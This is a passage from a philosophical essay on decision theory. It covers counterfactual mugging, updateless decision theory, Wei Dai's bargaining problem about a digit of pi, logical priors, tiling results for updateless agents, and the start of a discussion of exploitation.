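Meacham admits that cohesive decision theory has odd results of its own. An alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar would do best to go there and not drink, so the theory tells her to go, even if she expects to start drinking once she arrives. In a form of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the evidential version also tells you to take only the box that could have held a million dollars, even if you can see that it is empty. *On Functional Decision Theory* calls functional decision theory's recommendation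 in the transparent-box case "insane".

### The case against paying

Nesov's calculation uses a probability of one half each for heads and tails. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post from later in 2009, asks what justifies those probabilities. They were right before the toss, but you now know that the coin landed tails. If you use a probability of 0 for heads and 1 for tails, paying is worth −$100.

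You can admit that you would have bound yourself and still refuse, because you didn't bind yourself. Eve's case is different because her way of choosing leaves her worse off in the only world there is. After tails, someone who refuses Omega has $100 more than someone who pays, and refusing never harms her.

In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (updateless decision theory), Stastny (2023) asks what could motivate someone who isn't already updateless to act as UDT recommends. He points out that the updateless choice is by definition roughly the one that looks bad to you now. One motive he considers is that by committing today to pay in any future mugging, you can expect to do better if you ever face one. That is a good reason to adopt the policy, and a causal theorist can accept it as long as Omega makes its prediction after the commitment. But it doesn't apply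 to someone who first hears of the game after the coin has landed.

Meacham considers a similar complaint, that you should act on your current beliefs instead of your initial ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means "best according to current beliefs", the complaint assumes what it is meant to prove. He is right, but the argument for paying has the same weakness. It assumes that the value of a policy before the toss still matters after it, which the person who refuses denies. Each side can show that the other's choice is a mistake only by assuming its own standard.

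Examples closer to everyday life don't settle the matter either. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a lottery with two tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. While you are out, your friend Bob spends $100 on one of them for you, and it loses. Some readers thought you should pay him back, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others replied that you have a friendship with Bob to look after, and that he might have given you the winnings even if you weren't someone who would pay him back. Unlike a maximiser that never existed, Bob also actually spent money on your behalf.

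The low price may make paying easier to accept. In another reader's version, Omega demands that you murder fifteen people in return for secrets about safe AI that it would have revealed if the coin had landed heads. One person said they would do it, while another objected that you would more likely have gone insane than have received a real offer from Omega. The friendly AI has to give up 60% of the universe, so it too needs to be very sure that the maximiser would have kept its side of the bargain.

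### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Chris Leong and another LessWrong user independently devised a variant in which both sides of the coin work the same way. Whichever way it lands, Omega asks you for $100, and pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Here is what you would end up with after heads and after tails under each policy:

| Policy | After heads | After tails |
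|---|---|---|
| **Pay on both** | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| **Pay only on heads** | −$100 | $10,000 |
| **Pay only on tails** | $10,000 | −$100 |
| **Refuse on both** | $0 | $0 |

Someone who always pays ends up $9,900 ahead whichever way the coin lands, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. This is a serious problem for the rule that you should ignore whatever you would have done in outcomes you know didn't happen. If you follow that rule, you will refuse either way and certainly end up poorer than if you had paid.

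Leong's *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* replaces the reward with a penalty. Omega tosses the coin, predicts what you would do if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains the game, tells you the result and asks for $1. If Omega predicted that you would have refused, it does you a million dollars' worth of damage. Leong uses this case to argue against the assumption that you stop caring about possible worlds once an observation rules them out. Garrabrant, whom he quotes, thinks that every argument for maximising expected utility depends on this assumption.

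One reader objected that the new version is extortion, while the old one is a bribe, and that giving in to extortion encourages more of it. Leong answered that we should assume nobody will ever know and nothing we do can discourage Omega. Another reader refused to pay because the person Omega would punish doesn't exist. But if he would refuse however the coin lands, Omega predicts this and he suffers the damage in the real world.

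Neither version shows that you should pay in Nesov's original game. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, you get the $10,000 in the world you actually live in. If you know that you would choose the same way on heads and on tails, paying is evidence that the prediction that determines your reward was favorable, just as taking one box is in Newcomb's problem. An evidential theorist who has seen the coin can therefore pay without caring about the outcome that didn't happen. But in Nesov's game, your payment could have benefited only the you who saw heads.

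LessWrong calls updatelessness "all-upside" when it gives you a better result in your current situation, and "mixed-upside" when the benefits go to other possible versions of you. Newcomb's problem and the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma are all-upside, and counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside. The deal between the two AIs is also mixed-upside, because the friendly AI gets nothing back on heads.

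In an uneven version of this variant, Omega asks for $100 on heads and $200 on tails. Someone who pays $100 might refuse to pay $200, so she can no longer assume that she would make the same choice on both sides. If she treats the choices separately, refusing saves her money on each side, so she refuses on both and ends up with nothing. If she chooses one policy for both sides, she pays on either side and ends up with $9,900 on heads or $9,800 on tails. This is a reason to choose whole policies, but only in games where the better policy benefits you whichever way the coin lands.

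### Whether the other outcome happens somewhere

Nesov added a postscript to rule out an easy justification for paying. If the toss depends on a quantum event and our universe keeps splitting into branches, then about half of the branches contain a version of you who saw heads. She really receives $10,000 if you are both people who pay. Nesov therefore stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the branches, so almost nobody gets the $10,000.

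Without that stipulation, counterfactual mugging becomes an ordinary case of helping someone far away whose situation depends on your choice. An evidential theorist who cares about the other version of herself as much as about herself should pay, even though she knows her own coin landed tails. The other version needn't be in another branch, since a very large universe might contain someone just like her whose coin landed heads.

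Alice's toss works the same way. If it depended on a quantum event, there may be a branch where the maximiser is in control and humanity gets 40% of the universe, provided that the friendly AI keeps the deal here. Keeping the deal loses 0.37 in this branch and gains 0.63 in the other. If the AI weights the two branches equally and its choice fully determines the maximiser's, it should keep the deal when it is more than 58% confident that the other branch exists. For a $100 payment to Omega, the threshold is 1%. If the other branch doesn't exist, the friendly AI's paperclips benefit no human, and it can justify making them only by appeal to the policy of keeping such deals.

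If Omega predicts people by simulating them, you can't be sure that you are the real person when it asks you for $100. If you are the simulation, the real coin landed heads, and agreeing to pay causes Omega to give the real person $10,000. If you care about that person, you should pay if you think the chance that you are the simulation is more than 1 in 101. Even a causal theorist can accept this argument. It is harder to apply to the friendly AI, which would need to think it at least 37% likely that it is a simulation in a universe where the maximiser won. Omega and the maximiser may also be able to make their predictions without simulating anyone.

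### How early the starting point should be

The updateless theorist judges policies from some earlier moment, and there are many such moments to choose from. A reader of Nesov's post invented another being, No-mega, which asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. When you open a magic box, No-mega comes out with probability *p*, and otherwise Omega comes out and plays its usual game.

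Before you open the box, the policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. Suppose *p* is one half, Omega comes out, and the coin lands tails. The verdict changes twice as you move the starting point later:

| What you know at the starting point | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
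| **The box is still closed** | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| **Omega has come out, but hasn't tossed the coin** | $4,950 | $0 |
| **The coin has landed tails** | −$100 | $0 |

An updateless agent refuses to pay if it reasons from the point when the box is still closed, but pays if it reasons from the point when Omega appears. Some readers thought No-mega was unfair, because there might just as well be a being that rewards people for paying, and the two would cancel out. That objection is fair if you have no reason to think one is more common than the other. Here you do have a reason, because you know the chance that No-mega is in the box.

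In Alice's case, the starting point can also change how much the friendly AI owes. Suppose she took her coin at random from a drawer that held a fair coin and one that lands heads 90% of the time, and happened to take the fair one. If the AI starts from just before the toss, the Nash bargaining solution gives humanity 37% of the universe, so the AI owes 63% to paperclips. If it starts from before she opened the drawer, when the chance of heads was 70%, the solution gives humanity about 59%, so the AI owes about 41%. If it starts from after the toss, it owes nothing.

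Meacham considers several ways to choose the starting beliefs. He finds it arbitrary to use the first beliefs you ever had. Using them would also mean that the friendly AI owes nothing if Alice told it about the toss when she started it, but a large part of the universe if it found out years later. He finds it more attractive to use the beliefs you ought to have if you had no evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether those are the same for everyone, and if they aren't, two agents in identical situations could owe different amounts. He also mentions using the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in your situation. A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that philosophers still haven't settled what an agent's starting beliefs should be, and that these beliefs may not be simply subjective.

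A very early starting point can also remove the debt. If you don't yet have any reason to think paperclip maximisers are more likely than paperclip minimisers, the two cancel out.

Even a fixed starting point can lead to strange results. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a case where you pay Omega and it returns a week later with the same offer, based on the same toss. Your starting beliefs still give heads and tails equal chances, so paying again looks as good a policy as before. If Omega comes every week, you will have paid $5,200 after a year, even though you knew all along that the coin had landed tails.

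Another comment on the post suggests treating the starting probabilities as the result of a bargain between the two possible versions of you. The one who sees tails might agree to give up $100 so that the one who sees heads gets $10,000, but she needn't agree to do this an unlimited number of times. You could then stop paying at some point, though you would still have to work out how much the two versions would have agreed to.

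## Keeping a bargain after a calculation has gone your way

An unknown mathematical fact can replace a coin flip. Suppose Alice had used the millionth digit of pi to choose between her two AIs, picking the friendly one if the digit was odd and the maximiser if it was even. Before anyone calculated the digit, the 60/40 deal would have looked as good to both sides as it did with a fair coin. But once the friendly AI has calculated it, keeping the deal is harder to justify than it was with the coin, because the coin could have landed the other way and the digit could never have been different.

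### Wei Dai's bargaining problem

Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) puts you in the position of a paperclip maximiser. Omega tells you it calculated the millionth digit of pi, found it was odd, and therefore gave you control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a different universe and given it to a staple maximiser. You check the calculation and get the same answer. A staple maximiser then asks you to hand over control because, before you knew the digit, you would have agreed to swap.

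| | Who has control | If the controller keeps it | If the controller hands it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The digit is odd** | You | 10¹⁰ paperclips | 10²⁰ staples |
| **The digit is even** | The staple maximiser | 10¹⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips |

Before you know the digit, you give each case a probability of one half. If you both keep control, you expect ½ × 10¹⁰ paperclips. If you both hand it over, you expect ½ × 10²⁰, which is ten billion times as many, and the staple maximiser expects the same gain in staples. After the calculation, if you hand over control, you lose every paperclip you could have made.

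Let *w* be the weight you still give to the case where the digit is even, now that you know it is odd. Let *d* be the chance that the staple maximiser would have handed over control if you are willing to, assuming it wouldn't have otherwise. Being willing to give is then worth *wd* × 10²⁰ paperclips, and keeping control is worth (1 − *w*) × 10¹⁰. So giving is better if

*w* · *d* · 10²⁰ > (1 − *w*) · 10¹⁰.

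If the staple maximiser is certain to reciprocate, *w* only has to be more than about one in ten billion. If it has a 1% chance of reciprocating, one in a hundred million is enough. The dispute is therefore over whether *w* may be zero. With less extreme stakes, the size of *w* matters too:

| Bargain | What you give up | What you would have gained | Weight needed if the other side is sure to reciprocate |
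|---|---|---|---|
| **Dai's problem** | 10¹⁰ paperclips | 10²⁰ paperclips | 1 in 10 billion |
| **Counterfactual mugging with a digit** | $100 | $10,000 | 1% |
| **Alice's 60/40 deal with a digit** | 0.37 | 0.63 | 37% |

An agent that gave the impossible case a weight of 10% would hand over the universe in Dai's problem and pay Omega, but would break Alice's deal.

This weight differs from ordinary doubt about your arithmetic. If you and Omega both made a mistake and the digit is really even, you still control the same universe, and nobody controls the one that could hold 10²⁰ paperclips. A commenter on Dai's post treats the weight as a measure of how much you care about worlds where mathematical facts are different. Someone who cares about such a world roughly as much as the real one can give up control if she expects the staple maximiser to do the same there. The commenter admitted that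 this reasoning felt "silly and wrong".

### Writing a successor

Vladimir Slepnev, who found the proof that two FairBots cooperate, argued that *w* can't be zero for an agent that is willing to bet on digits of pi. He used counterfactual mugging with a digit, which he considered equivalent to Dai's problem. His argument, which he expanded in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), goes as follows:

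1. An AI can't yet calculate the millionth digit of pi. It has to write a successor program, P, which will have enough computing power to do so. The AI gets whatever P wins.
2. If the digit is odd, Omega will ask P for $100. If it is even, Omega will pay $10,000, provided that P would have paid if the digit had been odd.
3. Omega asks P for money only if the digit is odd, so the AI has just one thing to decide, which is whether P pays when asked.
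4. Making P pay amounts to a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. At even odds, that is worth $4,950.
5. An AI that accepts bets like this will write a program that pays.
6. A good decision theory does what it would have committed itself to do. An AI that already knows the digit should therefore pay as well.

The AI would then need what Slepnev calls a logical prior, a fixed set of starting weights for mathematical statements that it would keep using no matter how much it later calculated. He found this startling. To the successor, Omega seems to be demanding money on the grounds that 2 + 2 = 4. He also acknowledged that the argument might only show that probabilities are a strange way to represent logical uncertainty.

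The argument is convincing as advice to someone writing a program. Even a person who would keep her own $100 should write a successor that pays, because she will own the winnings and doesn't yet know the digit. But it doesn't follow that she should pay if she first hears of the bargain after calculating the digit. That conclusion requires the principle in step 6, which people who refuse to pay after an ordinary coin toss already reject. A comment on Slepnev's post makes a similar distinction between what kind of AI to write, where a logical prior is probably the right answer, and which decision theory to follow yourself, which seems a much harder question.

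### Whether a calculation is different from an observation

Nesov, who invented counterfactual mugging, objected to the third step, arguing that P doesn't have to follow a fixed instruction because it can calculate the digit and act on the result. Slepnev at first thought this refuted his argument. Another reader then pointed out that P learns nothing by calculating the digit, because it already knows the answer from Omega's asking. Nesov accepted that the AI has only one decision to make but thought it should decide not to pay.

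His reason was that you learn different things from an observation and a calculation. When you see that a coin has landed tails, you learn which of several worlds you are in. On the updateless view, the other worlds still count as much as before, so the policy of paying is worth just as much. When you calculate that a digit is odd, you learn that there was never a world where it was even. The policy of paying is then worth less than you thought, because the world where it would have benefited you doesn't exist. In Dai's problem, *w* is zero, and you should "take the whole pie".

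Nesov had previously argued for nearly the opposite view. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), he introduced the version with a digit of pi, partly to challenge the intuition that a coin could land either way but a mathematical truth couldn't. He changed his mind more than once while discussing Dai's problem in 2012. Dai asked him what he would do if Omega described the bargain before he could calculate the digit and offered to turn him into an agent that would later hand over control. Accepting seemed right, since it gave an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips.

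Nesov replied that he was confused. Before the calculation, both agents can expect a great deal from swapping. Afterwards, the winner can get only 10¹⁰ and the loser gets nothing, so learning the digit seems to leave them worse off whatever it is. He wondered whether the bargain really involved four agents, the actual winner and loser and an impossible pair, who could decide jointly by ignoring the digit. Later he went back to thinking that an informed winner should keep everything, because only the loser could ever receive the larger prize and the loser has nothing to offer. He then added a note saying he had changed his mind again.

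One reader of Slepnev's post doubted that the two kinds of uncertainty were so different. Suppose a safe contains an ordinary fact about the world, and its combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. You can learn what is in the safe by solving the problem, and your ignorance feels the same whether you think of it as being about the contents or the combination. The two kinds of uncertainty can therefore be hard to tell apart, but the safe could have held something else, whereas the digit could not have been different. Nesov's distinction still holds, but it supports keeping the universe only if you think that possible worlds matter and impossible ones don't. Someone who cares only about the actual world will refuse to pay in both cases, and Slepnev's updateless agent will pay in both.

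### What you would do if a falsehood were true

In Nesov's 2009 version, Omega asks you for $100 if a digit of pi is even. If the digit is odd, Omega pays you $10,000 provided you would have paid had it been even, so Omega has to work out what you would have done in that case. A program that calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd never loses money, because Omega doesn't ask for any when the digit is odd. The program also wins the reward if Omega predicts its behavior simply by running it. For example, the 10,001st digit of pi is 5, so the program calculates an odd digit and tries to pay, and Omega takes this as a sign that it would have paid if the digit had been even.

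Nesov's solution was for Omega to edit the program before running it. Omega finds the part that calculates whether the digit is odd, replaces it with the answer "even", and runs the rest. The edited program doesn't pay, so the cheat fails. The edit doesn't introduce a contradiction, because the result is an ordinary program that contains a wrong answer.

But Omega can only make this edit if it can find the right part of the program, and different ways of calculating can give different results. A reader of Nesov's post asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies the way schoolchildren do would get 38, but someone who works in binary may never use the fact that 3 × 3 is 9, and so would presumably still get 39. Dai concluded that there is no objective answer to what you would do if a false mathematical statement were true. Omega's answer depends on how Omega works, so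 an agent that knew Omega's code might have reason to rewrite itself to get the answer it wanted. Dai thought that if such problems are allowed, every decision algorithm will sometimes have reason to change itself.

A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* makes a similar objection. Omega wants to know what you would have done if the digit had been even and you had verified this. But if the digit is odd, you would have found that out when you tried to verify it. You could imagine that your calculation had gone wrong, but then you would be asking how you behave when you can't trust your own reasoning.

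#### Choosing the shorter proof

Slepnev welcomed another answer, which compares the lengths of proofs. Suppose the digit is odd. Since a falsehood implies everything, you can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent doesn't pay". But one proof may be much shorter than the other. If the agent's code tells it to pay whenever Omega asks, you can prove the first statement quickly from the code. To prove the second, you would first have to calculate the digit and derive a contradiction. Omega should therefore accept the statement with the shorter proof and treat the agent as one that pays.

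This rule has a drawback. If there were a very short proof that the digit is odd, an agent might be unable to ensure that there is an even shorter proof that it pays, and it is unclear why Omega should penalise it for that. One reply is that a mathematical fact may only work as a coin toss if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. If the bargain depended on whether 1 equals 1, for example, any agent would know the answer before it could commit to anything.

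A reader of *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), a post by the decision theorist Abram Demski, worked out a formal version. The agent can find only short proofs, while Omega can find medium-length ones, which are enough to simulate the agent. Calculating the digit takes a long proof. The agent can easily prove that paying leads to −$100 in one case and $10,000 in the other, a total of $9,900. To prefer refusing, it would need to prove that Omega would reward it anyway. But Omega rewards the agent only if it finds a medium-length proof that the agent pays. No such proof exists if the agent refuses and the digit is hard to calculate, so the agent pays.

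The reader who devised this model saw a large problem in the fact that the agent doesn't know the digit is hard to calculate, because proving that something has no medium-length proof is itself too difficult for it. The agent pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. Demski replied that an agent that assigns probabilities could learn from experience that certain facts are hard, as people do in cryptography. That seems reasonable for distant digits of pi, but whether the agent keeps the bargain then depends on a guess about how hard the mathematics is.

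#### Doubting your own calculation

Dai offered a way to avoid imagining false mathematics. If Omega predicts you by editing your program and running it, you might be the edited version. When you calculate that the digit is odd, either it is odd or Omega has altered your calculation to give that result. You can therefore believe that the digit couldn't have been different and still be unsure whether it is odd or even.

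This is the earlier argument that you may be a simulation, applied to a calculation instead of a coin. If the staple maximiser predicts you in this way, *w* is the ordinary probability that you are the edited version. In Dai's problem, a probability of one in ten billion is enough. As with the coin, you don't have this reason if the other agent can predict you without running a copy.

### Real cases with the roles reversed

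Another reader of Slepnev's post thought that you should hand over control because of what may happen in other real universes. If there are a great many universes, games like Dai's may be going on in many of them, based on different digits or other mathematical facts. In about half of these games, a staple maximiser will control a universe that is better for making paperclips. If its choice depends on yours, it is more likely to hand over control if you do. The 10²⁰ paperclips would then exist in a real universe, so they would count even if you gave impossible universes no weight.

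This is the kind of cooperation with distant agents that Oesterheld proposed, so it works only if agents with reversed roles really exist and their choices are linked to yours. If those agents are as common as agents in your position, a link of one in ten billion is enough in Dai's problem because the stakes are extreme.

Nesov considered this a different problem. Keeping every universe you win is best in each game taken separately, but sharing does better across all the games together. He accepted that you should cooperate if you can't isolate your game from the others, but thought this should then be stated in the problem. The defender of sharing granted that he had nothing useful to say if the game was isolated. He also noticed that his argument assumed that paperclips have no connection with pi. If an agent wanted pieces of paper stating that the millionth digit of pi is odd, you couldn't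 assume that its role would be reversed in half of all cases.

It also matters how Omega chose the digit. One reader of Dai's post imagined Omega using a quantum event to pick a number from 1 to 84, then checking that digit of pi. He thought you should cooperate, because about half of the possible choices would have put the other agent in control. If Omega instead searched for an odd digit, there may be no cases where the other agent would have been in control. Someone who searches for complicated false statements, and offers you a reward if they are true, can take your money every time. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski used the word "cheapskate" for an Omega that is likely to ask for money and unlikely to pay.

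A fair method of choosing statements can make it reasonable to honour a bargain even when the reward depended on a contradiction. Suppose you know that Omega picks statements by a process that selects true and false ones equally often. You might then agree to pay whenever it asks, because that policy pays well on average. You don't need to pretend that the contradiction could have been true, because other statements Omega might have picked are true.

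### How much mathematics to forget

Suppose none of these real cases exists, and the staple maximiser relies only on what you would have agreed to in ignorance. Dai asked how far this reasoning extends. If you should honour a deal you would have made before knowing the millionth digit of pi, perhaps you should also honour one you would have made before knowing that the first digit is 3, or that 1 + 1 = 2.

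He asked Nesov the same question with "the 10,000th digit of pi" replaced by "the 10,000th positive integer" and then by "0". Nesov thought that Omega could in principle edit your knowledge of any of these facts. But you use the fact that 0 is even in far more of your reasoning than a distant digit of pi, so removing it would be much harder and the result much less clear. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, one commenter considers an Omega that asks you for $1 now and would have given you $100 in return if the second prime number were 4. He first thought you might owe the dollar, depending on how Omega chose the statement, but later decided that you probably shouldn't pay unless Omega does some "really dramatic brain-editing".

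One proposal is that an AI should honour bargains only about facts its programmer didn't know when writing it. If the programmer knew the first digit of pi but not the millionth, the AI would honour bargains about the millionth digit but not the first. This gives a sensible answer to Dai's question about 1 + 1 = 2, since anyone who can write an AI already knows that. The proposal is harder to apply to people, because small children don't know that 1 + 1 = 2 but can't make bargains about it either, and there is no single later moment at which a person becomes able to.

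Even a clear starting point can give unstable results. Demski's example is a bargain that depends on whether a very large number is prime. Suppose the number has 100 digits, and Omega asks for $100 if it isn't prime and would have paid you $10,000 if it were. Before you run a full test, you can learn various things that change the probability:

| What you know | Probability that it is prime | Value of the policy of paying |
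|---|---|---|
| **Nothing about prime numbers** | 50% | $4,950 |
| **How rare primes of this size are** | 0.43% | −$56 |
| **Also that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it** | 1.6% | $64 |
| **That it isn't prime** | 0% | −$100 |

Each thing you learn changes whether you should pay. Demski wants an agent to ignore enough mathematics to give Omega the money, but not so much that it no longer understands the problem and acts at random. He doesn't see a natural way to decide how much it should ignore.

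Dai's problem can also arise for two people who are building an AI together and want different things. They could agree now on how much weight the AI should give to each person's goals, but they don't yet know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it can serve each goal. They could instead have the AI set the weights later, when it knows more, or bargain as if they knew even less than they do. As with the cake machine, agreeing early can be better for both, but once the facts are known, someone will be able to point out that the agreed weights were wrong. One commenter thought that a person with conflicting desires faces the same choice and should perhaps avoid merging them into a single goal too soon.

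### Building a logical prior

Slepnev's *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an attempt to write a decision procedure that ignores the right amount of its mathematical knowledge. The procedure should pay in a mugging that depends on a digit of pi, but it should still calculate the digit if someone offers it an ordinary bet, because refusing to would throw away a certain win.

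He and others at the workshop first tried to build mathematical theories one axiom at a time, rejecting an axiom only if it led to a short proof of a contradiction. This allows a theory in which the billionth digit of pi is wrong, because the contradiction takes too long to find. But the process can get stuck when adding a statement and adding its opposite both produce short contradictions. They then tried scoring theories by how many consistency checks they pass. This gave the wrong account of what follows from what, because it implied that both "arithmetic is consistent" and "arithmetic is inconsistent" would be true if the usual axioms of arithmetic held.

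The attempt that worked used random proofs, with probabilities that depend on their length. To find out what would happen if an agent paid, you sample valid proofs that start from "the agent pays" and end in a statement about its winnings. The more likely a random proof is to end in a result, the more probable you consider it. You can do this in one theory where the digit is odd and another where it is even, and weigh the two equally. Because you only sample proofs, you can continue even when one of the theories turns out to contain a contradiction.

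This still left the agent accepting even bets on the digit without calculating it. The solution was to have the agent choose a program to run instead of an action. The best program for an ordinary bet calculates the digit before choosing a side, while the best program for the mugging pays when Omega asks. The procedure does what Slepnev wanted, but it doesn't determine which false theories should get weight, or how much. Someone has to put the answer to Dai's question into the prior first.

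Later work started from the logical induction algorithm. *Math for AI safety* (2026) compares the algorithm's probabilities to prices on a stock market where no trader with limited computing time and limited risk can make unlimited profits. An agent can use these probabilities to judge how likely a partner is to cooperate before it has a proof either way. But *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists the lack of updatelessness about calculations as one of the two obstacles.

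*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, a 2017 post by Demski, proposes a compromise. The agent runs the algorithm for a short time and uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy for everything it may calculate later. If it stops before it knows the digit, it can choose to pay. Deciding when to stop is difficult. The early probabilities can be almost anything, so an agent that stops too soon may commit itself to a terrible policy. An agent that waits too long will already know the digit and refuse to pay.

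This difficulty is part of why Demski separated all-upside updatelessness, where you get the benefit yourself, from mixed-upside updatelessness. In all-upside cases, you can recognise the better policy without relying on a particular prior. One example is a version of Newcomb's problem where you can simulate the predictor but it can only reason about you in general terms. If you work out its prediction and then take both boxes, it will have expected that and left the closed box empty. Dai's problem is mixed-upside, so the answer depends entirely on how much weight you give to a world you now know is impossible. Demski thought an agent might need different methods for the two kinds of case, with firm guarantees in all-upside cases and weaker ones in mixed-upside cases.

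### Letting the weight fall over time

A weight that stays at one half forever is hard to accept. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* suggests that readers who would pay Omega every week for the same coin toss imagine that it keeps using the same binary digit of a mathematical constant instead. Demski expects many of them to feel, by the hundredth week, that they are wasting money on a world that isn't real.

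He considers a rule he calls Eventual Learning. At any time, the agent follows the policy that looked best given what it knew at some earlier time, but that earlier time moves forward without limit. The agent can honour a bargain about a digit it has only just calculated, but it eventually stops honouring each such bargain. In Dai's problem, *w* would start at one half and later fall to zero, so the answer would depend on how long ago you did the calculation.

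Demski doesn't fully endorse the rule, because an agent that expects to stop honouring its bargains has a reason to rewrite itself so that it keeps honouring them, as Slepnev argued. In the rule's favour, Demski points out that an agent needs a broad prior to learn about the world, and a broad prior will include strange possibilities. If the prior gives a 50% chance to a world of lizards who richly reward agents for acting on what they have learned, an updateless agent on Earth may refuse to pay Omega for the sake of lizards that don't exist. According to a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, being updateless is exactly right if you want to do as well as possible by your prior, but in complex environments updateless agents probably do worse on average, because they get trapped by bad priors and fail to coordinate.

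### Whether an updateless agent would stay that way

Slepnev's argument assumes that an agent shouldn't want to replace its own decision procedure. Until recently, nobody had published a proof that updateless agents meet this standard. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches several such proofs. In the paper, a property "tiles" if an agent with that property has no motive to change it over time.

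Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on how the agent behaves, not on how it produces that behaviour. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another in which it behaves the same way without doing so. For example, a robot could pretend to alter its circuits with a soldering iron, then act as the altered robot would have. The two policies are equally good in a fair world, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

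Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent leaves nothing to decide later and so never has to trust its later self. No realistic agent could choose its response to every possible observation in one calculation. They therefore turn to an agent that makes its choices one at a time. Such an agent can choose badly even in simple cases. Suppose you choose between a red and a green button, lose your memory of the choice, and then choose again. You get $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing otherwise. If each time you are fairly sure that your other choice is red, you will choose red both times and get $5 instead of $10.

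Their second theorem rules out such traps by assumption, and they call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable". The third replaces it with five others:

- Each act of rewriting changes only one other response and can't lead to further rewriting.
- Rewriting a response has the same value as would have come from giving the new response anyway.
- The agent expects its later choice to be at least as good as the best combination it could have picked in advance.
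- Its later choice is also the best one given what it does now.
- It knows which decision procedure it follows, though not what the procedure will choose.

Under these assumptions, the agent has no strict preference for rewriting itself. The third assumption is especially demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. An agent with limited computing power can't generally know this, so the theorem doesn't cover the agent in Slepnev's argument, which can't yet calculate the digit.

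They offer conjectures about such agents. They want an updateless agent to act on what it has learned unless it has a good reason not to, and they illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. Omega shows you some practice tosses before the real one. It asks for $10 if the coin lands heads and may give you $100 if it lands tails. Suppose the practice tosses suggest the coin lands heads 95% of the time. If Omega bases the reward on whether you would pay after seeing those same tosses, a policy of paying loses $4.50 on average, so you should refuse. If it averages over all the practice results you might have seen, you should pay, because the coin was equally likely to be biased toward heads or tails.

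Applied to mathematics, this suggests that you should use a fact such as 1 + 1 = 2 if the agent predicting you assumes that you know it. That would give a principled answer to Dai's question in cases where you know how the other agent makes its predictions. But Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to define what a calculating agent has "observed", because its beliefs change as it thinks, even when it sees nothing new. Sam Eisenstat proposes treating each new set of beliefs as an observation that the agent had already considered possible. Demski and colleagues expect that this and some further conditions will allow a better theorem, but they haven't proved it.

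A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to remove the need for unlimited computing power. It allows the agent to misjudge how good its later choices will be. It argues that the advantage the agent sees in rewriting itself can't exceed the total error in those judgments. If the agent faces its decisions repeatedly and its estimates improve, the average error falls to zero, and so does any average advantage from rewriting. The result also requires conditions on how the agent's choices in different situations are related.

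The agent's estimates improve because it sees the rewards of the choices it makes. In Dai's problem, you can see the 10¹⁰ paperclips that you give up, but never the 10²⁰ that a staple maximiser would have given you in a world where the digit was even. Experience therefore can't correct the weight you give to that world, so the follow-up's method of learning doesn't help you choose that weight.

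## Judging whether an agent has been exploited

Suppose the maximiser turns all its matter into people and you make no paperclips. In the example where a full exchange gives you 500 lives and the maximiser 1,000 tonnes of paperclips, you have 600 lives, 500 made by the maximiser and 100 by you. The maximiser has no paperclips, although it could have made 200 tonnes by ignoring you. Whether you have exploited it depends on what makes an advantage unfair, and on whether you can wrong a paperclip maximiser.

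To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001). A chess player who exploits a gap in her opponent's defence takes advantage of him, but not unfairly. Most philosophers also agree that an exploiter must gain something from the victim. An employer who refuses to hire people of a certain race wrongs them but doesn't exploit them, because he gains nothing from them.

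There is less agreement about whether the victim has to lose. Tormey held in 1974 that the exploiter gains only if the victim loses, a definition included in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But suppose a seller meets a hiker who is dying of thirst in the desert and demands $1,000 for some water. He seems to exploit her, even though the sale saves her life. She loses only compared with a fair sale, so we need a way to tell which sales are fair.

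### Four accounts of exploitation

Alan Wertheimer defined a fair price as what something would fetch in a competitive market where the traders are fully informed and under no undue pressure. He thought a person was exploited if she got a worse price because the other side took advantage of her special vulnerability or poor judgement. John Locke had a similar idea in 1661. He thought a merchant could justly charge more for corn in a starving Dunkirk than in Ostend, as long as the buyers could afford it, because that was the going rate there. But he thought it would be unjust to charge a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sold for £100.

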